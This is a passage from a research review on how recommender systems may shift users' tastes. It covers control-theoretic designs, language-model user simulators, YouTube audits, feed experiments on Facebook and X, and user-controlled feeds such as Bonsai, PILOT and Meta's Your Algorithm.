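If recommendations change tastes, h depends on the feed. A violent but permitted film might get the most clicks today and leave the viewer keener on worse material. Chee and colleagues built a policy that accounts for this and tested it with film ratings from 100 users in each of five genres, counting a film as harmful if its parental guide rated any type of content severe. For science fiction, the probability of a harmful choice was 3.7% under this policy and 5.4% under one that assumed fixed tastes, while acceptance of recommendations was 81% rather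 than 75%. The policy did better on both measures in all five genres. The starting tastes came from real ratings, but the researchers chose the rule by which tastes changed, so reducing harm may still lower acceptance among real viewers.

Chee and colleagues prove that the shortcut of repeatedly finding the best feed for current tastes, then predicting the tastes it leads to, can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. It can fail this way because the system treats tastes as fixed in each round, and the penalty again has no effect.

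### Control-theoretic designs

Engineers who design thermostats and autopilots routinely deal with systems that respond to their own output, and some researchers apply the same mathematics to recommenders. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* models users who influence one another's opinions. The recommender gets a reward for engagement, which the model measures as agreement between a user's opinion and the items shown. It pays penalties for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would settle without recommendations, for strong recommendations, and for items far from the user's current opinion. If every user and topic has the same weights, a sufficient condition for a well-behaved design is

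P + D + C > (E + 2C)² / (4(X + C))

Here E is the weight on engagement, and P, D, X and C are the weights on the four penalties in the order just given. If all four penalties have a weight of 1, stability is guaranteed only if E is below about 2.9. Some designs have no best recommendation, and in others the policy with the best score lets opinions grow without limit. So a penalty that is too small relative to the engagement weight may fail to prevent runaway drift.

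Mariano and Frasca (2026) stay within the safe range and examine how much information the system needs in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. The best controller may use everyone's opinions to choose each person's recommendation. Using only the opinions in that person's part of the network is more practical but less effective. Either way, the platform has to know people's opinions, so it again faces the problem of inferring them from clicks.

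*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Its system recommends content close to the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the social network. With 600 simulated users and 50 creators, matching only the user's own opinion (d = 0) produced distinct clusters. Setting d to 6 reduced the clustering but made users much less satisfied, while d = 3 removed most of the clustering and lowered satisfaction only slightly. The best value of d will depend on the network, and the model defines satisfaction as closeness to the user's opinion. The system reduces clustering by pulling people toward their friends' views, so someone with an unusual opinion could change a lot, which would probably count as drift under Carroll and colleagues' distance measure.

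### Simulated users built from language models

Some researchers try to fill gaps in logs by giving a language model a description of a user and asking it to respond as that person would. This is cheap and puts no real users at risk, but evidence is mixed on whether the simulated responses match those of real people.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies directly compare simulated and human users. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites tests of conversational recommenders in which language models deviated systematically from human behaviour. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), earlier research on AI assistants found that evaluations with simulated users estimated performance poorly and hid differences between demographic groups. If a forecast of feed drift also hid these differences, it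 could miss drift that affects only one group.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a simulated user's activity level changed the preferences that the language model expressed, which distorted measures of satisfaction. Many simulators describe tastes and activity level separately, on the assumption that activity affects only how long the person browses. If a new feed attracted more active users, such a simulation might show a change in taste where none had occurred.

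*Mirroring Users* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models on real users' feedback from recommender systems made the models' choices match people's preferences significantly better. But two simulators that match today's choices equally well can still predict different drift. For example, both might pick true crime 30% of the time, but one becomes more likely to pick it after each video and the other less likely. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) therefore includes causal responses in its criteria for a faithful simulator, along with realistic distributions of behaviour.

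Researchers could test this by repeating Leqi and colleagues' comics experiment with simulated readers. They would give the simulated readers the same 50 comics in the same two orders and check whether scores differ between the orders as the real readers' scores did. A simulator that fails would be a poor tool for forecasting drift, even if it predicts individual clicks well.

### A procedure before launch

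1. Choose the scale on which drift would matter and set a limit. For example, over three months, the share of choices from the most extreme fifth of a fixed menu may rise by no more than 5 percentage points.
2. Collect logs from several past policies, including some random recommendations, and record what else the system could have shown.
3. Fit several models with different choice rules. Include one in which tastes never change, because a forecast of changing tastes should at least predict behaviour better than that.
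4. Use the models to predict the results of an earlier randomised experiment that they were not trained on, preferably one that measured choices from a fixed menu. Note the largest error, especially where a model predicted too little drift.
5. Simulate the current policy, the new one and a random one for the same users over the full three months. Report the results by group, since a small average can hide a large change among a few people.
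6. Compare the new policy's path with users' initial preferences, natural preference shifts and the path under the current policy. If it is far from all three, check which items are responsible and whether users might simply be learning.
7. If the drift looks harmful, add a cap, more diversity or a penalty, then run the simulation again and record the cost in engagement.

The platform should stop the launch if the predicted drift plus the largest error from step 4 exceeds the limit for any sizeable group. If the limit is 5 points, the forecast is 3 and the largest past error is 4, the actual drift could be 7, so the policy fails. If no model predicts the earlier experiment better than the model that assumes fixed tastes, the platform has no usable forecast of preference change and should not release the policy to everyone. It could still try the policy on a small random group and stop early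 if drift exceeds the same limit.

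## Measuring drift on live platforms

Researchers outside a platform can rarely see its logs or decide who gets which ranking, so they study live feeds by running automated accounts, recording what volunteers watch, or changing volunteers' feeds in the browser. Platforms have also worked with academics on a few experiments. The results often seem to conflict, partly because these methods measure different things.

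### What each method can detect

An automated account, often called a sock puppet, is a browser controlled by a program. Researchers have it play a set of videos to build up a history, then record what the platform recommends. Because the account has no preferences, it can reveal changes in the feed but not in a person. Counterfactual bots are automated accounts that copy a real person's viewing history up to a certain point, so that researchers can compare the recommendations after that point with what the person went on to watch.

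In a browsing panel, volunteers install software that records the pages they visit, often for months. The records show what real people choose, and some panels also log the recommendations on screen. But if someone's viewing grows more extreme each month, researchers can't tell from the panel alone whether the recommendations caused it.

Experiments can measure a feed's effect because they change the feed for a random group. A company can run one itself, or researchers can run one without the company's help, using a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts before they appear on the screen.

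| Method | What the system shows | What people choose | What people want or believe | Period in the main studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Yes | No | No | Up to 20 recommendations |
| Counterfactual bots | Yes | Only past choices, replayed | No | 60 to 120 videos |
| Browsing panels | Sometimes | Yes | Only with added surveys | Months |
| Platform experiments | Yes | Yes | Attitude surveys | About three months |
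| Browser extensions that rerank | Yes | Yes | Attitude surveys | Ten days to six months |

Attitude surveys do not measure changes in viewing preferences, because someone can come to dislike the opposing political party more and still want the same videos.

### What YouTube recommended to automated accounts

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *The New York Times* that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos, whatever they start with. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this a rabbit hole in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In a filter bubble, by contrast, the recommendations needn't become more extreme.

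Early audits used accounts with no viewing history, and their results depended on what the researchers counted. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites Ledwich and Zaitsev's study of 800 political channels as evidence that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral content. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) cites the same study for its finding that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Both can be true if more recommendations led from extreme channels to moderate ones than the reverse.

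An account with no history also misses personalisation. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, therefore trained 100,000 accounts. Each played 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds each. To place a video on the scale, the researchers looked at which public figures its sharers on Twitter followed:

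slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

Here R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing figures, so the slant runs from −1 to 1. After training, each account opened its homepage. It also started from a random political video and followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times.

The homepages were strongly personalised. The first video was very left for 58% of very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of very-right ones. Even so, 16% of very-left accounts got a right or very-right video first.

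The audit found little sign of a rabbit hole. As very-right accounts followed recommendations, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. For very-left accounts and videos, it went from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages cover only videos already beyond 0.6 in either direction, so they can't move far, but the changes are small even so. In their 2022 draft of the same audit, Haroon and colleagues reported changes of 0.05 and 0.06 and wrote that YouTube directs users to increasingly radical content. In the published version, they call the changes substantively small.

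The share of very-right videos is a better measure. For very-right accounts, this share was 70% higher at the first recommendation than among the starting videos, but only 37% higher at the twentieth. It was therefore lower at the end of the trail than at the beginning, which looks more like a filter bubble that appears at once than gradual drift. Haroon and colleagues conclude that congenial recommendations increase deeper in the trail, but the 37% figure compares personalised recommendations with random starting videos.

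The audit's most worrying result is that channels on published lists of conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic content rose from 1.2% to 2.5% of recommendations over the first ten steps. Their share then declined, possibly because the lists omit channels that appear deeper in the trail. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one listed channel, but even a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps would be enough to reach a third of accounts. The lists are also broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as for QAnon.

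### What volunteers watched

Real viewers don't always click on the top recommendation. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked 915 people with a browser plug-in, and 9.2% of them watched at least one video from an extremist channel. *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, reports that 22.1% of these participants watched a channel in the "Alternative Influence Network", a loose group that ranges from white nationalists to conservatives and libertarians. Haroon and colleagues report that less than 1% of the recommendations people followed led to an extremist channel.

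They also cite an earlier panel of more than 300,000 people, in which homepage recommendations led to 8.5% of views of extreme videos and recommendations beside videos led to another 31.8%. These results are consistent with the figure of less than 1% because the percentages are shares of different totals. Suppose people follow 6,000 recommendations and watch 100 extreme videos, 40 of them through those recommendations. Recommendations then account for 40% of extreme viewing, although only about 0.7% of followed recommendations led to an extreme video.

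According to Liu and colleagues' summary of a later article by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already, and watching such channels was correlated with hostile attitudes toward women. Recommendations could still have introduced people to the channels originally.

Evidence on change over time is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a study of nearly six million commenters, in which people who commented on milder alternative channels were more likely to comment later on alt-right ones. But Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that panels have found no average increase in extreme viewing over months or within a session. Some people can move a long way toward extreme content without changing the average, and comments don't show why those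 people moved.

### Comparing recommendations with a real viewer's next choices

Hosseinmardi and colleagues built bots to test whether a feed full of far-right videos might still be less partisan than what its user would have watched anyway. They took 125 histories of 120 videos each from a large American panel, 93 of them from viewers who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's next 60. The other three each followed a different rule for 60 videos, choosing the top sidebar recommendation, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

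With centrist histories, the four bots ended up watching similar material. With far-right histories, all three rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the person had. For the bot that always took the top recommendation, each far-right video among the first 60 widened this gap in partisanship by about 0.003. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the videos' partisan scores. The gap did not grow or shrink noticeably over the 60 steps.

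The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a viewer's habits do. Bots followed 44 far-right viewing histories for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, regardless of how long the bots had followed the far-right history. On the homepage they declined more slowly, and a few remained after 90 videos.

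Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the person and the bot the user's "preference", and conclude that YouTube, if anything, moderates what people watch. The study's design doesn't fully support this interpretation. YouTube recommended some of the person's own next 60 videos, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the taste behind the rest. The comparison with bots can show that YouTube's recommendations are now milder than what the viewer watches, but not how the viewer's tastes developed.

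A feed that scores as less partisan may simply be less political, since nonpolitical content such as cookery videos would also score as moderate. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports on an audit of 685,842 short videos, in which recommendations tended to lead viewers of political clips toward ordinary entertainment.

The bots' results also apply only to recent years. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody can rerun the older version to find out whether its critics were right.

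### Short exposure to slanted recommendations

Bots can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues tested real people on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video. The other participants got two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

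Compared with the balanced menu, the slanted menu led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in the menu is enough to explain these figures without any change in taste.

Attitudes hardly moved. The experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons found none. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted menu moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

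The fourth experiment tested a rabbit hole directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the researchers detected no difference in opinion between the two groups afterwards. Moderates' opinions did vary with the side the videos took, so the survey could detect persuasion.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months of exposure could have effects that one session doesn't. A shift of 0.002 per session would be far too small for them to detect, but over a hundred sessions it could add up to 0.2 if none of it wore off.

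### Turning a ranking off, and turning one on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users. Some people got a chronological feed, and others got feeds without reshared posts, with fewer posts from like-minded sources, or without political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

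This is strong evidence that removing these features for a few months does little to people's politics, but weaker evidence that the features never had an effect. Everyone in the experiments had already spent years with the ranked feed, and the chronological feeds contained many more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might have offset any benefit of removing the ranking.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether past exposure matters. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. The assignment could turn the algorithm on for the 24% who had been using the chronological feed, or off for the other 76%.

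The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying on the same feed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
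| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for turning it off was 0.02 in the same direction, precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 in the liberal direction. Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

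Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the ranking would leave those posts in place. This could also explain why Meta's experiments found no effect on polarization, while quitting Facebook altogether reduced it in a 2018 experiment.

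I find this explanation convincing but unproven. The researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They use a different group to infer that its effects persist. Those people had chosen the ranked feed or never changed the default, and may respond differently for other reasons. The data on followed accounts also covers only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed.

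Users in the experiment shifted toward one side rather than each toward their own extreme, and Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift. This is consistent with a constant tilt in the ranking, like the one in the AI-agent audit of X. But the ranking also promoted activists from the user's own side to both Democrats and Republicans, and part of the tilt became self-sustaining once people had followed the recommended accounts.

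### Changing which posts people see

Switching the whole ranking changes many things at once, whereas a browser extension can target one kind of post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic norms. A post counted if it expressed at least four of eight such attitudes, which included support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. These posts made up about 11% of the participants' feeds.

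The experiment ran for ten days before the 2024 US election and had 1,256 participants. Three days of ordinary use were followed by seven of treatment. In one trial, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones that matched the participant's politics. Participants then rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with their control groups, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their warmth 2.1 points higher (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points lower (0.2 to 4.8).

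These results are good evidence that a feed's content can affect feelings toward the other side, especially since three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The size of the effect is less certain. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one trial and rose by only 23% in the other, yet the two effects were about equally large. A few such posts may cause most of the harm, or the estimates may be imprecise. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so some of the effects probably fade quickly.

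Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their extension reordered feeds for six months around the same election, and they analysed 9,386 people. Participants either kept their normal feeds or had one of five new rankings:

- one moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- one did the same and also moved down insults and outrage
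- one replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties
- one replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value
- one added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political positions

Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the decrease equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the decrease came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, but only two were significant on their own, the one that added news and the one that combined constructive posts with fewer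 insults.

Without a pre-experiment survey, detecting an effect this small would take around 21,500 people per group. Stray and colleagues had such a survey, but their result only just met the usual standard of significance and was one of ten main outcomes. I'd treat it as suggestive on its own, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues also found a small improvement, as did Levy's earlier experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook.

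The new rankings reduced time spent by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 on X. Although the rankings reduced hostility a little, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers detected no change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

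### Which predictions hold up

Good evidence supports the selection argument, which holds that ranking by engagement fills a feed with attention-grabbing posts even if nobody's tastes change. Posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and more of them came from activists. Milli and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets than users wanted. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, while political posts got more than non-political ones. The ranking may therefore promote hostile posts mostly because they are political.

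The theory also predicts that a system can have lasting effects on what its users see. The clearest example is the accounts people followed on X after seeing them in the ranked feed. Following an account affects the loop much as a change in taste would, though the two aren't the same.

On recent versions of YouTube, recommendations alone mostly do not lead steadily to more extreme content. Audits found little or no movement along trails of recommendations, and Liu and colleagues' analysis of transcripts found that extreme videos led to slightly milder ones. YouTube's sidebar also does not behave like a bandit algorithm that gives every past click equal weight. After 120 far-right videos followed by 30 moderate ones, such an algorithm's record would still be 80% far right, but the sidebar had almost stopped recommending far-right videos by then. The homepage has a longer memory and behaves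 more like the models.

These audits can't detect runaway interests, because automated accounts have no interests. Short experiments can't test for them either. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, even the most strongly reinforcing item would raise the probability of a click from 62.2% to only 62.5% over five exposures. The panels are a better test. In the same model, an interest needs about 490 exposures to grow from mild to so strong that a click is nearly certain, which takes seven weeks at ten videos a day. If such growth were common for extreme content, panels that lasted many months should have shown average consumption rising, and they didn't.

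Another assumption in doubt is that opposing views drive people further apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this into their simulated recommender, but in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, none of the rankings that added posts from the opposing side appeared to increase polarization. The posts were carefully selected, though, and ordinary partisan attacks from that side might have a different effect.

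Predictions about shared rankings remain almost untested on live platforms. In the laboratory experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, one group's clicks changed what later readers saw. But when an extension reranks a few thousand feeds, likes from millions of other people still determine which posts the platform supplies, and creators keep writing for the usual ranking, which is Clementson's objection to such experiments. Meta's experiments and the switch between feeds on X have the same limitations.

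### The sceptics' reading and the reply

Hosseinmardi and colleagues think that popular accounts overstate how manipulative algorithms are and that people's own preferences matter most. They point to research showing that when Parler, a right-wing social network, closed, its users found similar material elsewhere. The attitude experiments give sceptics more support. Slanted recommendations had little effect on nearly 9,000 people, the Meta experiments detected no effect, and six months of feeds designed mainly to reduce polarization changed it by less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation. If deliberate redesign achieves so little, ordinary ranking is unlikely to explain much of a country's political division.

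These experiments may understate the effects of feeds. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so participants may have had little exposure to the changes. An average can also hide larger effects on a susceptible minority. If a feed moved 1% of users by half a standard deviation, the average would move by 0.005 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that Stray and colleagues found and too small for any of these experiments to detect. But people could use this argument to dismiss any null result, so to test it, researchers would have to say in advance who is susceptible and then study those people.

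The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also predicts larger effects if a whole platform changes its ranking, because less polarized people share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but the second effect could go either way. Creators might learn to write posts that a classifier scores as compassionate or curious when they are neither, just as they learn to write headlines that get clicks.

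The sceptics have the better case about rabbit holes on YouTube since 2019, but their case is weaker for X, where seven weeks of the ranked feed changed people's views on current events and a week with fewer hostile posts changed their feelings about the other party. Neither side has much evidence about how a ranking affects a whole network. A platform could gather some by changing the ranking for entire communities at once, such as language regions or Reddit forums, so that people mostly read posts by others with the same ranking and creators have a reason to adapt. But the effective sample size would be closer to the number of communities than to the number of users, so effects as small as those found so far would be very hard to detect.

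## Feeds ranked by goals that users set

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or platforms chose how to rank the feed. Users can also set the goal themselves by writing an instruction, moving a slider or picking topics. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes written instructions so that feeds follow people's conscious goals and not just their habits. By late 2026, researchers had built several such systems, and the large platforms offered simpler controls. Nearly all of them could still use engagement at some stage.

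### How a stated goal becomes a ranking

Suppose a user writes "more local news, less anger". A language model, or a smaller classifier trained for the purpose, reads each candidate post and scores how well it matches the instruction, from 0 to 1. The system can rank posts by this match alone or combine it with its usual engagement prediction, for example as

score = a × engagement + (1 − a) × match

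If a, the weight on engagement, is 0, the feed ranks posts only by how well they match the user's instruction. If a is 1, the instruction has no effect. For example, a furious post about a referee might score 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for match, while a report on a council meeting scores 0.3 and 0.8. The council report ranks higher only if a is below about 0.54. Two platforms could therefore offer the same text box and interpret the request equally well, but show very different feeds because they chose different values of a.

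Scoring posts against each person's own wording is expensive, because every user needs a separate score for every post. If the system considers 1,500 candidates per visit, 100,000 users who each open the app once would need 150 million scores. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, delay and safety among the reasons why few large feeds use language models as recommenders. It is cheaper to label each post once for a fixed set of qualities and let users weight them, but users can then ask only for those qualities.

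### Bonsai and PILOT

Bonsai builds feeds for Bluesky, an open social network where outsiders can write their own ranking algorithms. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into suggested sources and criteria for including or excluding posts. Bonsai gathers posts from those sources, which can be accounts, lists, hashtags, searches or existing feeds. A language model scores the posts against the criteria, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking. The user can inspect and edit every stage.

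El Malki and colleagues interviewed 15 Bluesky users in two phases over several weeks. Participants found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, and could separate what they wanted to see from what they tended to click on. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found a strain. Their feedback suggested combining such feeds with engagement-based ones. The study explored how people build these feeds and did not measure how much the content improved.

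PILOT, another Bluesky system, uses language models more sparingly. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a ranker that follows explicit rules. A post's score falls as the post ages, and goes up or down if the post matches something the user has weighted. A language model can suggest rules for the user to accept, but it doesn't score posts. The same preferences and posts therefore always produce the same order, which a stray click can't change.

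In the first study, seven people built feeds in sessions of about an hour. They used filters for things they were sure about and weights for milder preferences. They almost always added exclusion filters just after seeing a post they disliked. Some could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't find a keyword for it, so the researchers added support for written requests and for topics that the system infers from a post's meaning.

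Ten people then compared three versions of the controls, all with the same ranking method and sources. The simplest version had only buttons for reacting to a post. The middle one added filters, written requests and a visible list of stored preferences, and the fullest also had weights, a history, and explanations of why each post had appeared. Seven of the ten found that the system had wrongly guessed why they reacted to a post. For example, if someone asks for fewer posts like one in which a favourite scientist complains about an airline, the system might show fewer posts from the scientist.

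More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and several participants found a simpler version more demanding. Their trust depended mostly on whether they could see what a control had done and fix mistakes. A study of ten people is better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. Even if the ten had been a random sample of users, a result of seven out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

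### Ranking posts by the values they express

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) takes its fixed list of qualities from Schwartz's theory of basic human values in psychology. The theory lists 19 values, such as caring, achievement and novelty, and describes which of them tend to conflict. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and users set weights that move posts up or down according to those values. If a user gave caring a positive weight and achievement a negative one, a post about neighbours cooking for a sick friend would rise and a boast about a promotion would fall.

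The researchers tested this on people's own X feeds, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they took the weights from a questionnaire about each person's values. In the second, participants set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Everyone then saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one in X's original order and one ranked by values, and tried to identify the value-ranked one. They could tell the two apart, but this became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the difficulty levelled off.

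Across 188 reranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.06. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of posts that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, so about 53% of pairs kept their order. This shows that value controls can change a ranking almost completely. But a random shuffle would keep about 50% of pairs in order, so the blind comparison is better evidence that the new ranking reflects what people asked for. That comparison tests only whether people can recognize the feed they requested, and they might still prefer the other one.

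### Where engagement still enters

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reordered posts that X had already selected. Suppose an engagement-based system selects 100 posts from a much larger pool, and only five are about local news. A user who asks for local news and reads 20 posts will see at most five about it, however high they set the slider and however much local news the pool contained. If they read all 100, they will see the same posts with or without reordering.

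Bonsai and PILOT don't depend on one platform's selection, but users can choose existing feeds as sources, and those feeds may rank by engagement. A Bonsai user who gives weight to popularity also brings back the influence of people who like and share the most.

MySky, a Bluesky feed that grew partly out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, deliberately keeps engagement and lets users adjust it. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe sliders for each stage of the system. The first set controls where posts come from, and raising one source lowers the others. In the settings they show, the shares are:

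| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Posts liked by those accounts | 20% |
| Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Popular posts from the whole network | 25% |

So 70% of the mix depends on somebody's likes or on popularity before ranking begins. The system then scores each post for how likely the user is to engage with it and for how constructive it is. Users can weight each score with a slider, and both sliders are at 0.5 in the settings shown. A third slider covers politics. If the software adds the weighted scores, this is like setting a to 0.5 in the earlier formula. Finally, the system penalizes repeated authors and topics.

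DiResta and Kramer argue that a purely chronological feed has its own bias, because people who post the most get the most attention and it is hard to discover anyone new. MySky at least makes the trade-off visible. Users can set how much weight constructiveness gets, but they can't change how the classifier defines it. A user who thinks the classifier rates bland posts as constructive can only lower that weight.

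### Controls on the large platforms

Threads lets users tell the system which topics they want to see more or less of. In its text about a Threads control, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* gives one reason for offering users more say: the main feeds of the major apps now consist mostly of posts from accounts that users never chose to follow. Meta's *User Control* also lists custom feeds on Threads, which users build around chosen topics or people.

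Meta brought a similar control, also called Your Algorithm, to Facebook in October 2026. Facebook builds a list of interests from a person's activity, and the user can add or remove topics or describe what they want to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026). Users can also mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested". These buttons date from 2022, when they were called "Show more" and "Show less" (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). Facebook may now also ask follow-up questions, which people can answer in their own words.

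Language models interpret the answers, and the system combines them with existing signals such as viewing and engagement. Meta says recommendations can respond within the same session. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that the announcement gives no formula for weighting stated preferences. Facebook users can therefore write the instruction without knowing the value of a from the earlier example.

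Instagram offers topic controls for its main feed, Reels and Explore page, and TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that TikTok's topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Instagram also lets people reset their recommendations, but a reset doesn't give the system a new goal, and the system then starts learning from their behaviour again.

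### When an instruction and behaviour conflict

Users' clicks don't always match their stated preferences. When Meta introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, it noted that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content. Its models could learn from billions of likes and other interactions, but from far fewer explicit requests. Meta's engineers added these requests to the existing recommender as another source of information.

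A user's request can also stop affecting the feed while their later behaviour continues to shape it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes "Show more" and "Show less" as temporary changes to the ranking scores of a post and others like it. Hutchinson reports that an interest added through Your Algorithm gets extra weight only for a limited period.

To see why this matters, suppose a user's predicted engagement is 0.8 for true crime and 0.6 for cookery. They ask for less true crime, and the system subtracts 0.3 from its score, but halves this penalty every week. True crime falls to 0.5, below cookery, but a week later it is back above it at 0.65. The user hasn't changed their mind or clicked on anything. If they had watched a few true-crime videos in the meantime, their predicted engagement might have risen and brought the topic back sooner. (These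 numbers are invented, since Meta doesn't publish the real ones.)

Meta lists the probability that someone will click "Show more" among the predictions behind Facebook's recommendations. One signal for this prediction is how often the person has recently watched a video for 30 seconds or more. "Show more" is meant to let people correct what the system infers from their viewing, but it feeds a model that relies partly on that viewing.

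There are good reasons to let some requests expire. A feed that obeyed every past click on "less" could become oddly narrow. A person who dislikes one cookery video may not want to lose all cookery videos permanently, and the PILOT study shows how easily a system can misread such a reaction. Goyal and colleagues also warn of "preference debt", the work of clearing out old rules that no longer match what someone wants.

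But a deliberate request to stop recommending a topic is different from a quick reaction to a post. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a disease while a friend waits for test results. After reassuring results, the reader loses interest in the disease, but the feed may keep recommending posts about it. He would keep "show less" flexible, while an explicit pause or removal would last for its stated period unless the user changed it. This seems sensible because the system can still adapt, and users don't have to guess when their decisions will lapse.

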